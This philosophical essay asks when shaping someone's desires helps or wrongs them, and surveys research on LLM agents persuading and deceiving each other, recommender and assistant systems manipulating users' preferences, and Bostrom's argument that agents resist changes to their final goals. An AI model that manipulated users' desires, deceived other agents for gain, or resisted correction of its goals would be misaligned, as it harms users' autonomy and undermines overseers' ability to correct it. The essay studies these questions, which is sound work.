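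*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations in which some agents were instructed to promote a policy statement to others in a network. With one persuader, between 69% and 83% of the other agents moved towards its position in the sparser networks, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest. With two opposing persuaders, average positions ended up much closer to the model's position without persuasion. But the persuaders received no reward for succeeding, and an agent's position on a policy can change because of new beliefs about its effects, without any change in values.

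In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) ran 480 debates about the causes of climate change. They gave one model in each debate a position to argue, and in half the debates they also told it to manipulate its partner, but this didn't reliably increase its influence. On a scale from 0 to 6, the models with assigned positions moved by 1.5 points on average, and their partners by 1.1. The subject was a question of fact, so the debates tested changes of belief rather than desire.

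In other studies, a model could gain by influencing another. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that models negotiating the time of a meeting could reliably get what they wanted by deceiving each other. But deception works through false beliefs, and a model that agrees to meet at nine may still prefer noon. Knowing what another agent wants may not help much. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a seller model gained no advantage from a summary of the buyer's preferences, and often just satisfied them. The small language model that learned to exploit its partner in the prisoner's dilemma did gain by changing the partner's weights, but nobody tested whether the partner had acquired a new desire.

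A study could combine the missing pieces. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), whose persuaders tried to influence people, points out that a persuader can make its target care more about the features that favor its proposal. Suppose a model that sells cars earns extra for every sunroof. Researchers could measure how much a buying model will pay for a sunroof before and after talking to the seller, while keeping the buyer's beliefs about what sunroofs do fixed. They could then remove that conversation from the buyer's context and have it buy from a different seller, to see whether it still wanted a sunroof. If the first seller promoted sunroofs only when they earned it more, that would be evidence that it was shaping the buyer's preferences for its own gain.

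## By whose desires should a change of desires be judged?

A buyer who has learned from a seller to love sunroofs may be glad she paid extra for one, although a week earlier she would have called it a waste of money. The trumpeter's neighbour is in a similar position if she makes him altruistic and he does nothing to change her. His payoff falls from 1 to 0 by his old preferences, but keeping quiet while she plays is worth 4 by his new ones.

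It is tempting to compare the 4 with the 1 and conclude that he has gained. But the numbers only show how he ranks the outcomes at each time, and there is no agreed way of comparing the two scales. Before the change, he preferred a night of mutual noise to being the only quiet one, and afterwards he has the opposite preference. To say whether he is better off, we have to side with one of these rankings or find another standard. (Whether she has wronged him is a further question.)

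### The desire machine

Forrester explains in *The Desire Machine* why it is too conservative to judge a change of desires by the desires a person had before it. This standard seems natural because people normally make decisions by what they want now. But people tend to bring about what they want, so someone who stops wanting to be an astronaut is less likely to become one. Judged by her old desire, losing it was a mistake. The same is true of nearly every lost desire, so by this standard adults should never have given up what they wanted when they were five.

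If we judge by later desires instead, growing up no longer counts as a mistake. But suppose a person could come to want either to go to Mars or to take up woodworking. Each change is the better one when judged by the desire it would give her, so we need a way to break the tie. Woodworking is much easier, so she is more likely to fulfil that desire. But if easy desires are better than difficult ones, the best desires are those that are already fulfilled.

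The desire machine is the extreme case. It uses minor neurosurgery to make a person desire everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates her any more, and since she has no reason to change anything, she sinks into lethargy. Unlike Robert Nozick's better-known experience machine, which gives people the illusion that the world matches their desires, the desire machine really does fulfil their desires, by changing them to match the world. Anyone who thinks that well-being consists in having fulfilled desires therefore seems committed to recommending it. Forrester thinks it would clearly be bad for the people who enter it. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, raises a related problem about desires that are satisfied trivially, and argues that desire-fulfilment theories of well-being need a principle for adding up satisfied desires.

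Alph would have no use for this machine, because a Bett who wanted whatever happened would never pick up a stone. But a tyrant might want to put his critics in it. The trumpeter does something similar if she makes the man content with a situation that suits her.

One reply is that a change of desires is rational only if it makes a person's desires more coherent, for example by dropping a desire for something she knows is impossible. The desires the machine gives her are not a coherent extension of the ones she had before. Forrester objects that an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of a five-year-old's either. The coherence test also permits too much, since Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. Even if it would be irrational to enter the machine, a life spent entirely inside it would still have more fulfilled desires than an ordinary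 one.

Forrester prefers to say that desires can be fitting or unfitting, just as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. The more fitting a desire is, the more its fulfilment adds to a person's well-being. People in the machine desire every injustice that occurs, and fulfilling such desires does them little good. What is fitting can vary between agents, so a dog can fittingly want dog food even if its owner can't. But this standard doesn't depend entirely on what anyone actually wants, so Fyfe could not accept it as a source of reasons. The standard also might not count against the trumpeter. If caring about one's neighbour is more fitting than caring only about oneself, the man may be better off with his new desire, even though she gave it to him to exploit him.

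### Does Bett gain anything?

Bett had no desires before Alph injected him, so there are no earlier desires by which to judge the change. After the blue serum, he wants to scatter stones and does so for ten hours a day, so his life is going very well by the standard of his later desires.

In 1998, the philosopher Christoph Fehige defended antifrustrationism, the view that a fulfilled desire is no better than no desire, while a frustrated desire is worse. On this view, Bett can only lose from the injection. As long as Alph keeps gathering, Bett is no better off than before, and if Alph falls ill once all the stones are scattered, Bett will have a desire that he can't fulfil. If only Bett's good mattered, Alph should throw both syringes away.

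An analogy with promises makes this view more attractive. Johann Frick, who has defended a similar view about creating people, notes that we have no reason to make extra promises just so that we can keep them. Perhaps, in the same way, we have a reason to fulfil Bett's desire once he has it, but no reason to give it to him so that we can fulfil it. The online essay *against conditional beneficence* calls accounts like Frick's "purely negative" because aiming for "if Bett has a desire, it is fulfilled" is logically the same as aiming to avoid "Bett has a desire and it is not fulfilled". Neither aim gives us a reason to want Bett to have any desires.

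Forrester takes the opposite view, that a person with no desires would be better off with some. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, starts from the idea that satisfying a desire is good and asks what the corresponding bad is, whereas an antifrustrationist recognises only the bad. Ordinary examples don't settle the matter. A girl who discovers that she loves string quartets seems to gain something, but an antifrustrationist can say that music fulfils desires she already had, such as the desire not to be bored. Bett had no such desires, so anyone who thinks he gains must think either that fulfilling a new desire is good in itself or that he gets something else out of it, such as pleasure.

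Antifrustrationism implies that creating easily satisfied desires does nobody any good, which removes one reason for using the desire machine. But it leaves a reason to remove desires that are hard to satisfy. A drug that erased all of a disappointed person's desires would leave none of them frustrated, so, other things being equal, it would be as good for him as the machine.

### Why agents resist

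If Bett had wanted to build a wall, the blue serum would probably have meant that nobody built it. It would have been no consolation to him that he would later be happy scattering stones. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a general argument for this kind of resistance:

1. An agent has some final goal, meaning something it wants as an end, that it can still promote in the future.
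2. It is more likely to promote this goal in the future if it still has it then.
3. Therefore, it has a reason now to prevent changes to the goal.

This applies only to final goals, because an agent should be ready to change its means whenever it learns something new. Bostrom thinks that for software agents, keeping the same goals may matter more than survival. A program that can copy itself may lose little when one copy is deleted, if the other copies have the same goal.

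The argument doesn't apply equally to every desire. Nora may want tea this afternoon only if she still feels like it then, in which case she has no reason to protect the desire. A father who wants his child to do well usually wants this whether or not he will still care in ten years, so he has a reason to refuse a pill that would make him indifferent. The same is true of bad desires, so a man who wants others to suffer has a reason to avoid anyone who might cure him.

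An agent who has a reason to resist a change may still fail to prevent it. By his old preferences, the man loses 1 if the trumpeter changes his desires, so he would give up anything less than 1 to prevent it. She gains 4, so she has a reason to put up to four times as much effort into changing them.

Bostrom describes four kinds of situation in which an agent may choose to change its own final goals:

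- Other agents can see its goals. For example, nobody may be willing to make a deal with it unless it adopts keeping its commitments as a final goal and lets them verify this.
- Other agents care what its goals are. It may then have a reason to change them, either to please those agents or to annoy them.
- It cares what its own goals are. A person might want to become someone who is moved by compassion.
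- Keeping a goal costs too much. A program might delete the part of its goals that concerns an event which will almost certainly never happen, if storing that part takes up a lot of memory.

People also accept changes in their desires that they foresee. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. She may want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or she may want the experience of being a parent, which brings this change with it.

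### Changing by agreement

When agents can see each other's goals or care what they are, they may have reason to agree to change together. Suppose each neighbour could take a serum that would give them an altruism weight of 0.8. The man would value the results as follows:

| Who takes the serum | Value by his old desires | Value by the desires he would have after taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1.8 |
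| Only he does | 0 | 4 |
| Only she does | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 3 | 5.4 |

If both take it, each is better off than if neither does, whichever desires we judge by, so they can agree on this change without first deciding which desires should count. If only he takes it, the two standards conflict.

But by his old desires, he would do best if she took the serum and he poured his away. She has the same temptation, so neither should go first without some assurance. They could get it if they could see each other's goals. Bostrom suggests that agents who can change their goals flexibly and transparently could use this ability to enforce deals. For instance, the neighbours could take the serum together and each check that it had worked on the other. They might also bargain over the dose. Any weight above 2/3 will make them both keep quiet, so by their present desires, neither has a reason to accept more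 than that.

She could also give him something in return for changing alone. Suppose they both value it at 2. He then gets 2 instead of 1 by his old desires, and she gets 5 − 2 = 3 instead of 1. With a weight of 0.8, he will still want to keep it, because he counts her gain from getting it back as only 1.6. With a weight of 2, he would want to give it straight back. So before accepting such a deal, an agent has to consider whether it will still want what it receives once its desires have changed.

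### AI systems that can change their users

An AI system trained to give people what they want may also change what they want, so its developers have to decide which desires count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food and feeling satisfied, but she might have been horrified at the start to know this would happen.

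Researchers usually model such a system as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states *s*, a set of actions *a*, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a single reward function that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a whole family of them, one for each "cognitive state" θ that the person could be in. The system's actions can change θ as well as *s*, so the model needs the probability

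T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*),

where *s*′ and θ′ are the next state and the next cognitive state. They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Here θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as beliefs and emotions as well as desires, so changing θ is not always preference-shaping.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The natural Bob scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. The conspiracy theorist gives these scores of 100 and −100 respectively. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts ten times:

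| Who judges | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| The natural Bob | 100 | −1,000 |
| The conspiracy theorist | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |

No policy is best by both of Bob's reward functions, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. The last row adds up the rewards Bob would give at each step. If converted, he objects once, with a reward of −100, and then approves nine times. A system trained to maximise this total would convert him if it planned at least three steps ahead. Over two steps, it would get 0 by converting him and 20 by leaving him alone, but over three steps the totals would be 100 and 30.

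Adding up the scores of different Bobs also assumes that they all use the same scale, as would comparing the man's 4 with his earlier 1. The natural Bob could prevent his conversion by scoring it at −1,000 instead of −100, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores.

Most people would probably side with the natural Bob. But Carroll and colleagues describe another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them whenever she is tired. Many people would side with the energised Diana, though others might think the trainer should leave her alone. If it is right to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, no rule based only on the numbers can get both cases right.

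### Eight standards

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system and test them on several examples, including one adapted from Parfit. In that example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to do so, but he would hate being a poet.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Is Bob converted? | Is Derek pushed into poetry? |
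|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as he is at each step | Yes | No |
| Final reward | The person as he is at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | The person as he was at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have been without the system | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must not alter how his cognitive state develops | No | No |
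| Myopic reward | The person as he is now, with no thought for later steps | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state he could be in, none of which may do worse than without the system | No | No |

Derek's case shows that judging by earlier desires doesn't always protect them. He first wants to be a poet, so a system that maximises his initial reward will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this makes him stop wanting it and he then scores −10 for each further step. Initial reward can also lock a person into the desires he had when training began. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would have kept him one.

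Making a system short-sighted can remove its reason for slow manipulation, but not for clickbait, which is rewarded immediately. A system that plans further ahead will take into account that clickbait makes people lose trust in its recommendations.

Under two objectives in the table, the system leaves both Bob and Derek alone. Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, so the system also leaves her on the sofa. ParetoUD allows the system to influence a person only if every reward function he could come to have ranks the result at least as high as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved for one reward function without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, every conspiracy theory lowers the natural Bob's total by 110, so only doing nothing passes.

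The neighbours' agreement would pass a similar test, because both are better off by their old desires and their new ones, while one-sided shaping would fail it. But agreements like theirs may be rare. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either restrict a system to influence that is unambiguously good, and accept that it will often do nothing, or decide for themselves which influence is acceptable and risk getting it wrong.

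This conclusion rests on simple invented examples, but they are enough to show that each objective can fail. The model also assumes that designers know all the possible reward functions and how they change, which makes the task easier than in practice. The comparison with existing systems is looser. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender system trained on clicks resembles one that maximises real-time reward. Language models trained on people's ratings of finished replies come closer to maximising final reward, which could help explain why they flatter users.

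### Evidence from people who use chatbots

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether talking to an AI changes whom people want to talk to. In two experiments, participants said whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for future conversations of this kind, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared whichever partner people had initially preferred.

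In a longer study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The change depended on what they had talked about:

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
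|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison with people who didn't. But the researchers assigned the topics at random, which makes it likely that the personal conversations caused much of the difference.

It is less clear that these people's ends had changed. In the short experiments, people who had wanted a human but talked to an AI rated its emotional support much more highly afterwards. They may have wanted comfort all along and learned of another place to get it, much as Nora goes to the shop when there is no tea in the kitchen. If so, their earlier desires would support the change. But if some of them came to care less about confiding in other people, their earlier desires might count against it. Shi and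 colleagues didn't separately measure how much people cared about confiding in others.

They also found that people whose chatbots more often validated their feelings were more likely to prefer an AI at the end, even after adjusting for their initial preference. This correlation may not be causal, since people who were warming to the chatbot may have told it more about their feelings. If validation does have this effect, a company that trains a chatbot to keep its users coming back could change their preferences without intending to.

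*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for influence on people's values in real chatbot conversations. Its criteria for "value judgment distortion" include cases where an AI gives a confident moral verdict when it could have helped the user clarify their own values. Such a verdict shows that the AI may be influencing the user, but researchers would also have to follow the user to find out whether it changed what the user wanted.

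*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to limit how much a system may shift a person's preferences, both in each step and in total over a given period. This avoids choosing between earlier and later desires each time, but somebody still has to decide what to measure the shift from, and a small change can do more harm than a large one. Suppose a rule stopped anyone from raising a neighbour's altruism weight by more than 0.5. The trumpeter could still exploit the man, since he will keep quiet while she plays if his weight is above 1/4. But the neighbours could no longer agree to become altruistic enough to both keep quiet, because each would need a weight of at least 2/3.

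## When does changing someone's desires wrong them?

A limit on how far a person's desires may shift doesn't settle which methods of changing them are acceptable. The trumpeter's neighbour might come to care about her because she befriended him, or because she drugged his tea. He would have more to complain about if she drugged him, even if he ended up with the same altruism weight either way.

### Fyfe's defence of Alph

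In *Desirism Book*, Fyfe briefly defends Alph's use of the serum. He accepts that Alph treats Bett "as a means only". But he argues that Alph doesn't force Bett to do anything Bett doesn't want to do, and that Alph gives Bett ends that fit with Alph's own instead of sacrificing Bett's interests.

This defence is reasonable if Bett starts with no desires. But suppose he already wants to build a wall. Although he scatters stones willingly after the injection, Alph had to force the injection on him, and sacrificed the wall by doing so.

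Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, discusses a similar case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth, who is in the same department, doesn't work as hard but is thriving in her own way. The dean has Beth hypnotised into becoming Ann's psychological twin. Beth now works hard because she wants to, but Bales thinks it natural to say that the dean has severely damaged her autonomy, meaning her ability to govern her own life. Ann's autonomy is intact. Since the two women now have the same desires, the difference must lie in how they came to have them.

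If Bett wants to build a wall and Alph hides the serum in his food, Bett also loses his chance to refuse or bargain. If Bett has no desires, he loses nothing by not knowing, because he has no reason to refuse. But he has no reason to agree either, so Fyfe can't defend the injection by saying that Bett would have consented.

Fyfe's defence is weakest if the serum makes Bett want to serve Alph whatever the cost. Alph would have even more reason to use this serum than the blue one, because Bett would remain useful if Alph needed something other than scattering. Bett would also keep working with a broken foot, so Alph could ruin Bett's health without forcing him to do anything. If Bett's interests are whatever he wants, Alph wouldn't be sacrificing them. To say that Bett has a complaint, we need an idea of his interests that doesn't depend entirely on his present desires.

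### Four tests

David Brink (2008), answering a question about advertising, says that shaping people's preferences in ways that "bypass their agency" fails to respect those people, even if they can satisfy their new preferences. He imagines someone whom the Toronto Maple Leafs have brainwashed into wanting only to play hockey, and isn't sure that we should be especially concerned to satisfy that desire.

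Bypassing a person's reasoning is one possible sign that an influence wrongs her. We can also ask whether the influence is hidden, whether she could accept it on learning of it, and whether she can later revise the desire. Typical cases might come out like this:

| Influence | Does it bypass her reasoning? | Is it hidden? | Could she accept it on learning of it? | Can she revise the desire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
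| Serum | Yes | Only if someone gives it secretly | Perhaps, but the serum may be the cause | Only if she has other desires that give her a reason to |
| Praise | Partly | Rarely, though the motive may be | Usually, if the praise was sincere | Usually |
| A parent's teaching | At first | Often from a small child | Often, once she grows up | Usually, if she encounters other ways of living |
| Advertising | Often | The advert isn't, but its method may be | Sometimes | Usually |

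The bypassing test is difficult for Fyfe, who thinks no argument can commit a person to wanting something as an end. If every change of ends therefore bypasses reasoning, a strict version of the test would condemn all moral education. A more useful test is whether the person can notice, question and resist the influence. A woman whose friends praise her generosity can consider whether they are right or are after her money. She can also notice that a car advert shows an empty mountain road when she drives mostly in traffic. She can do nothing like this with a serum already in her blood.

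Influence can be manipulative even if it relies on reasoning. Suppose a builder pretends to belong to a customer's church so that she will want to hire him. His plan works only if she infers that they share values.

Open influence can also be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that a man could use on a friend, such as nagging her continually or making it clear that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship unless she does what he wants. She would know what he was doing. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, counterexamples have "crippled" attempts to define manipulation as hidden influence, the subversion of autonomy or the bypassing of rationality.

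Someone's acceptance of a change to their desires is poor evidence that it didn't wrong them if the change produced the acceptance. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers gave it an overwhelming desire to fly into the Sun and send back data until it dissolves. It knows why it has this desire and joyfully approves. Similarly, if the trumpeter told her neighbour that she had made him altruistic to exploit him, he might forgive her because he now cares so much about her. We could ask instead whether he would have accepted the change beforehand, but we can't usefully ask this about a small child.

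Being able to revise a desire matters most when parents teach their children, because a small child can't yet assess what she is taught. A father who teaches his daughter to love the family's religion gives her more control over her life if he also lets her meet people who don't share it. But whether someone can revise a desire doesn't by itself determine whether she was wronged. If Beth's hypnosis had worn off after a month, the dean would still have wronged her. And a mother may be unable to stop loving her child, although nobody has wronged her by causing this love.

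Robert Noggle's influential account focuses instead on the influencer's own standards. As *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes it, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the *manipulator* regards as the proper standards for belief, desire or emotion. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers this the most significant attempt to clarify the idea. On this account, an advertiser manipulates his customers if he tries to make them want a third watch while thinking nobody should want one. A father who tries to make his daughter love honesty, and sincerely thinks she should, isn't manipulating her. Alph has no opinion about what Bett ought to want, and the dean presumably thinks students should want to work. If so, neither is a manipulator in Noggle's sense. The dean still wrongs Beth, so changing someone's desires can be wrong without being manipulation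 of this kind.

### Designing someone who wants to serve

The dean replaces desires that Beth already has, whereas the makers of an artificial person could choose its desires from the start. Philosophers have debated whether it would be wrong to build AI systems that want to serve people. The debate is mostly about possible future systems that would matter morally for their own sake, as people do.

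In *Designing People to Serve*, Steve Petersen argues that building people who want to serve could be permissible. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can make a person with almost any built-in desires, and asks which kinds of people we may make with it. He thinks that making someone much like us would be no worse than having a child. People who had evolved over millions of years to love science or art far more than we do would be no less free than we are. An exact copy of one of them, made by the machine, would be just as free, even though somebody had chosen its desires. The same reasoning applies to a person who loves helping others, and Petersen can find no principled reason to object to making one who loves doing laundry.

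He denies that the launderer's makers would be using it merely as a means, because it would be pursuing its own ends as well as theirs. But they would have to respect those ends. If it reasoned itself out of its love of laundry, it would be wrong to make it continue. If there was no more washing to do, they should dirty some clothes for it to wash. Alph doesn't meet this standard, because if he found an easier way to scatter the stones, he would have no reason to leave any for Bett.

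Petersen also asks who could complain. The launderer did not exist before it had its desires, and if its makers had chosen a love of sculpture instead, they would have made a different person. So if its life is worth living, they haven't made it worse off. This is a version of the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. It is unclear whether Alph could use this argument. Fyfe describes Bett as a person who exists before he has any desires, so Alph could have given him different desires and a better life. But if a person can't exist before he has desires, there was no Bett to wrong until the serum took effect.

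Real AI systems may not start fresh in this way. Bales points out that training which gives a system some desires and later replaces them could amount to brainwashing, which Petersen isn't defending.

### Freedom to reconsider

Schwitzgebel and Garza think that a person's history matters even if nobody has overwritten any earlier desires. They compare Sun Probe with Second Probe, which has robot parents, goes to robot school and encounters many values before it decides to become a solar scientist. It eventually launches itself into the Sun too. By then it may differ from Sun Probe only in its memories, but they argue that its choice is more autonomous because it had time to consider alternatives.

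They therefore propose that any AI with a human-like capacity to reflect on its values should have a long enough opportunity "to explore, discover, and possibly alter its values". Humility also supports this proposal, because future thinkers, including artificial ones, may be wiser than their makers, and it would be foolish for the makers to fix these thinkers' values in advance.

Petersen can accept much of this. He assumes that his artificial people could reflect on their desires, and an artificial infant could have a childhood just as Second Probe does. But he says the launderer might be about as unlikely to reason itself out of its desire as we are to give up eating and sex. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that a person should be able to reconsider the values others have instilled, and should tend to do so. The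 remaining disagreement is about how likely the launderer must be to question its love of laundry. Humans are not equally free to question all their desires either, so it would be unreasonable to demand that every one of the launderer's desires be easy to lose.

Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that an AI free to reconsider its values would be less useful and more dangerous, because its makers couldn't predict what values it would end up with. They suggest that it might be wisest never to make AI sophisticated enough to deserve this freedom.

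### Self-respect

Schwitzgebel and Garza also want such an AI to appreciate its own value. Their example of one that doesn't is Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile. He adopts all his owner's preferences, however foolish, so he has to find something else to want if his owner dies. If his owner prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, Robo-Jeeves has to adopt the same circular preferences.

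Schwitzgebel argues that we should recognise other people's moral worth, and that it would be odd to make an exception for ourselves. Suppose you see a train full of passengers in a mirror and regard them all as worthy of respect. It would be strange to change your mind about one of them when you realised it was you.

Schwitzgebel doesn't think that humble work shows a lack of self-respect. A food service custodian at his university has been tidying the student cafeteria since the 1980s. He enjoys the job, likes talking to professors, and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. But someone like him would leave if the job became bad enough, and wouldn't give up his motorcycle just because someone else wanted it. Schwitzgebel says that a soldier may admirably die to save a child, but would be making a mistake if he died to save the child's left hand.

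A defender of Robo-Jeeves could reply that Robo-Jeeves may know he matters as much as his owner and just not want what most people want for themselves. Schwitzgebel would probably say that appreciating one's worth includes being ready to stand up for oneself, as well as believing in that worth. That is plausible for humans, who nearly always have something of their own to protect. For Robo-Jeeves, it depends on whether his legs matter for his sake even if he would happily lose them. Schwitzgebel accepts that classical utilitarians, who care only about pleasure and suffering, will probably disagree with him.

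The objection also applies less clearly to a Bett who only wants to scatter stones, because he has no interest in what Alph wants and so doesn't put Alph's desires above his own. In this respect he resembles Sun Probe, which Schwitzgebel and Garza find the hardest of their cases to judge. But neither Bett nor Sun Probe has had a chance to discover anything else worth doing.

### Autonomy

Bales objects even to servants who are happy, free to leave and never asked to do anything wrong. The servants he considers are about as intelligent as humans and have no desires unrelated to serving. Such a servant wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat. Bales thinks that an agent can hardly govern itself if it has to check what someone else wants before it can want anything. He compares the servant to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife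 who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites only the guests he wants to see, though she still has some independent desires and the servant has none.

His other objection is that the servant was given its desires to make it a tool. Bales thinks that giving someone her central desires for this purpose reduces her autonomy. Everyone's desires have outside causes, and he doesn't think that this alone reduces anyone's autonomy. The objection applies to a robot that wants only to vacuum, even if it doesn't care what humans want. It also seems to apply to Bett.

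Bales's argument may seem to condemn too much, including breeding labradors to enjoy fetching, which people did partly because it was useful to hunters. He answers that labradors have plenty of desires that don't depend on ours, and often want to fetch more than we want them to. For the same reason, he allows that an AI with many other desires might serve humans to some extent without losing its autonomy.

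Bales answers the non-identity argument by denying that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the restroom can wrong her even if she is no worse off with the new dish. But he overrides a choice she has already made, and a newly created servant has no earlier choice to override. Bales also uses an example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple has a child in order to sell it into slavery. This seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life at all. The comparison with the willing servant isn't exact, because an enslaved child would probably long to be free and the servant never would.

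To answer this, Bales relies on the view that we wrong a person if we create her without one of the central goods of a flourishing life, and he counts autonomy as one of them. His argument depends on autonomy being good even for someone who will never want it. Bales thinks it is, because agency itself deserves respect. He admits that he may be projecting a human concern onto a different kind of mind, though he doubts it. Petersen sometimes feels that something is "ethically fishy" about pressing the buttons, but without a better objection he doesn't give this feeling much weight.

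### Does reciprocity remove the complaint?

Suppose the two neighbours, instead of agreeing to take the altruism serum, each secretly put it in the other's tea. They still gain equally, by their old desires and by their new ones, so neither can accuse the other of exploitation. (If one of them had taken nearly all the gains, the other might still feel exploited.)

But each has bypassed the other's judgement. If the man finds out, he can object that he wanted to decide for himself whom to care about, and telling him how well he has been sleeping doesn't answer that objection. His complaint may be hypocritical, since he did the same to her, but that doesn't mean she did nothing wrong. Reading someone's diary is still wrong even if they have read yours.

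If they had discussed the serum and taken it together, they would have had the same gains without this complaint. But explicit agreement isn't always necessary. People rarely agree in advance to become friends, but each can see that the other is being kind, wonder why, and keep their distance if they don't like the answer.

Alph's first injection is defensible because Bett had no ends to reason from, and so no judgement for Alph to bypass. Their desires also fit together, but that doesn't justify the injection. Fyfe is therefore right that Alph doesn't wrong Bett by bypassing his judgement, although Schwitzgebel and Garza would still want Bett to have a chance to discover other things to do. If Bett took that chance and began to want a wall, Alph would have a reason to inject him again, but Bett would now have a reason to object.
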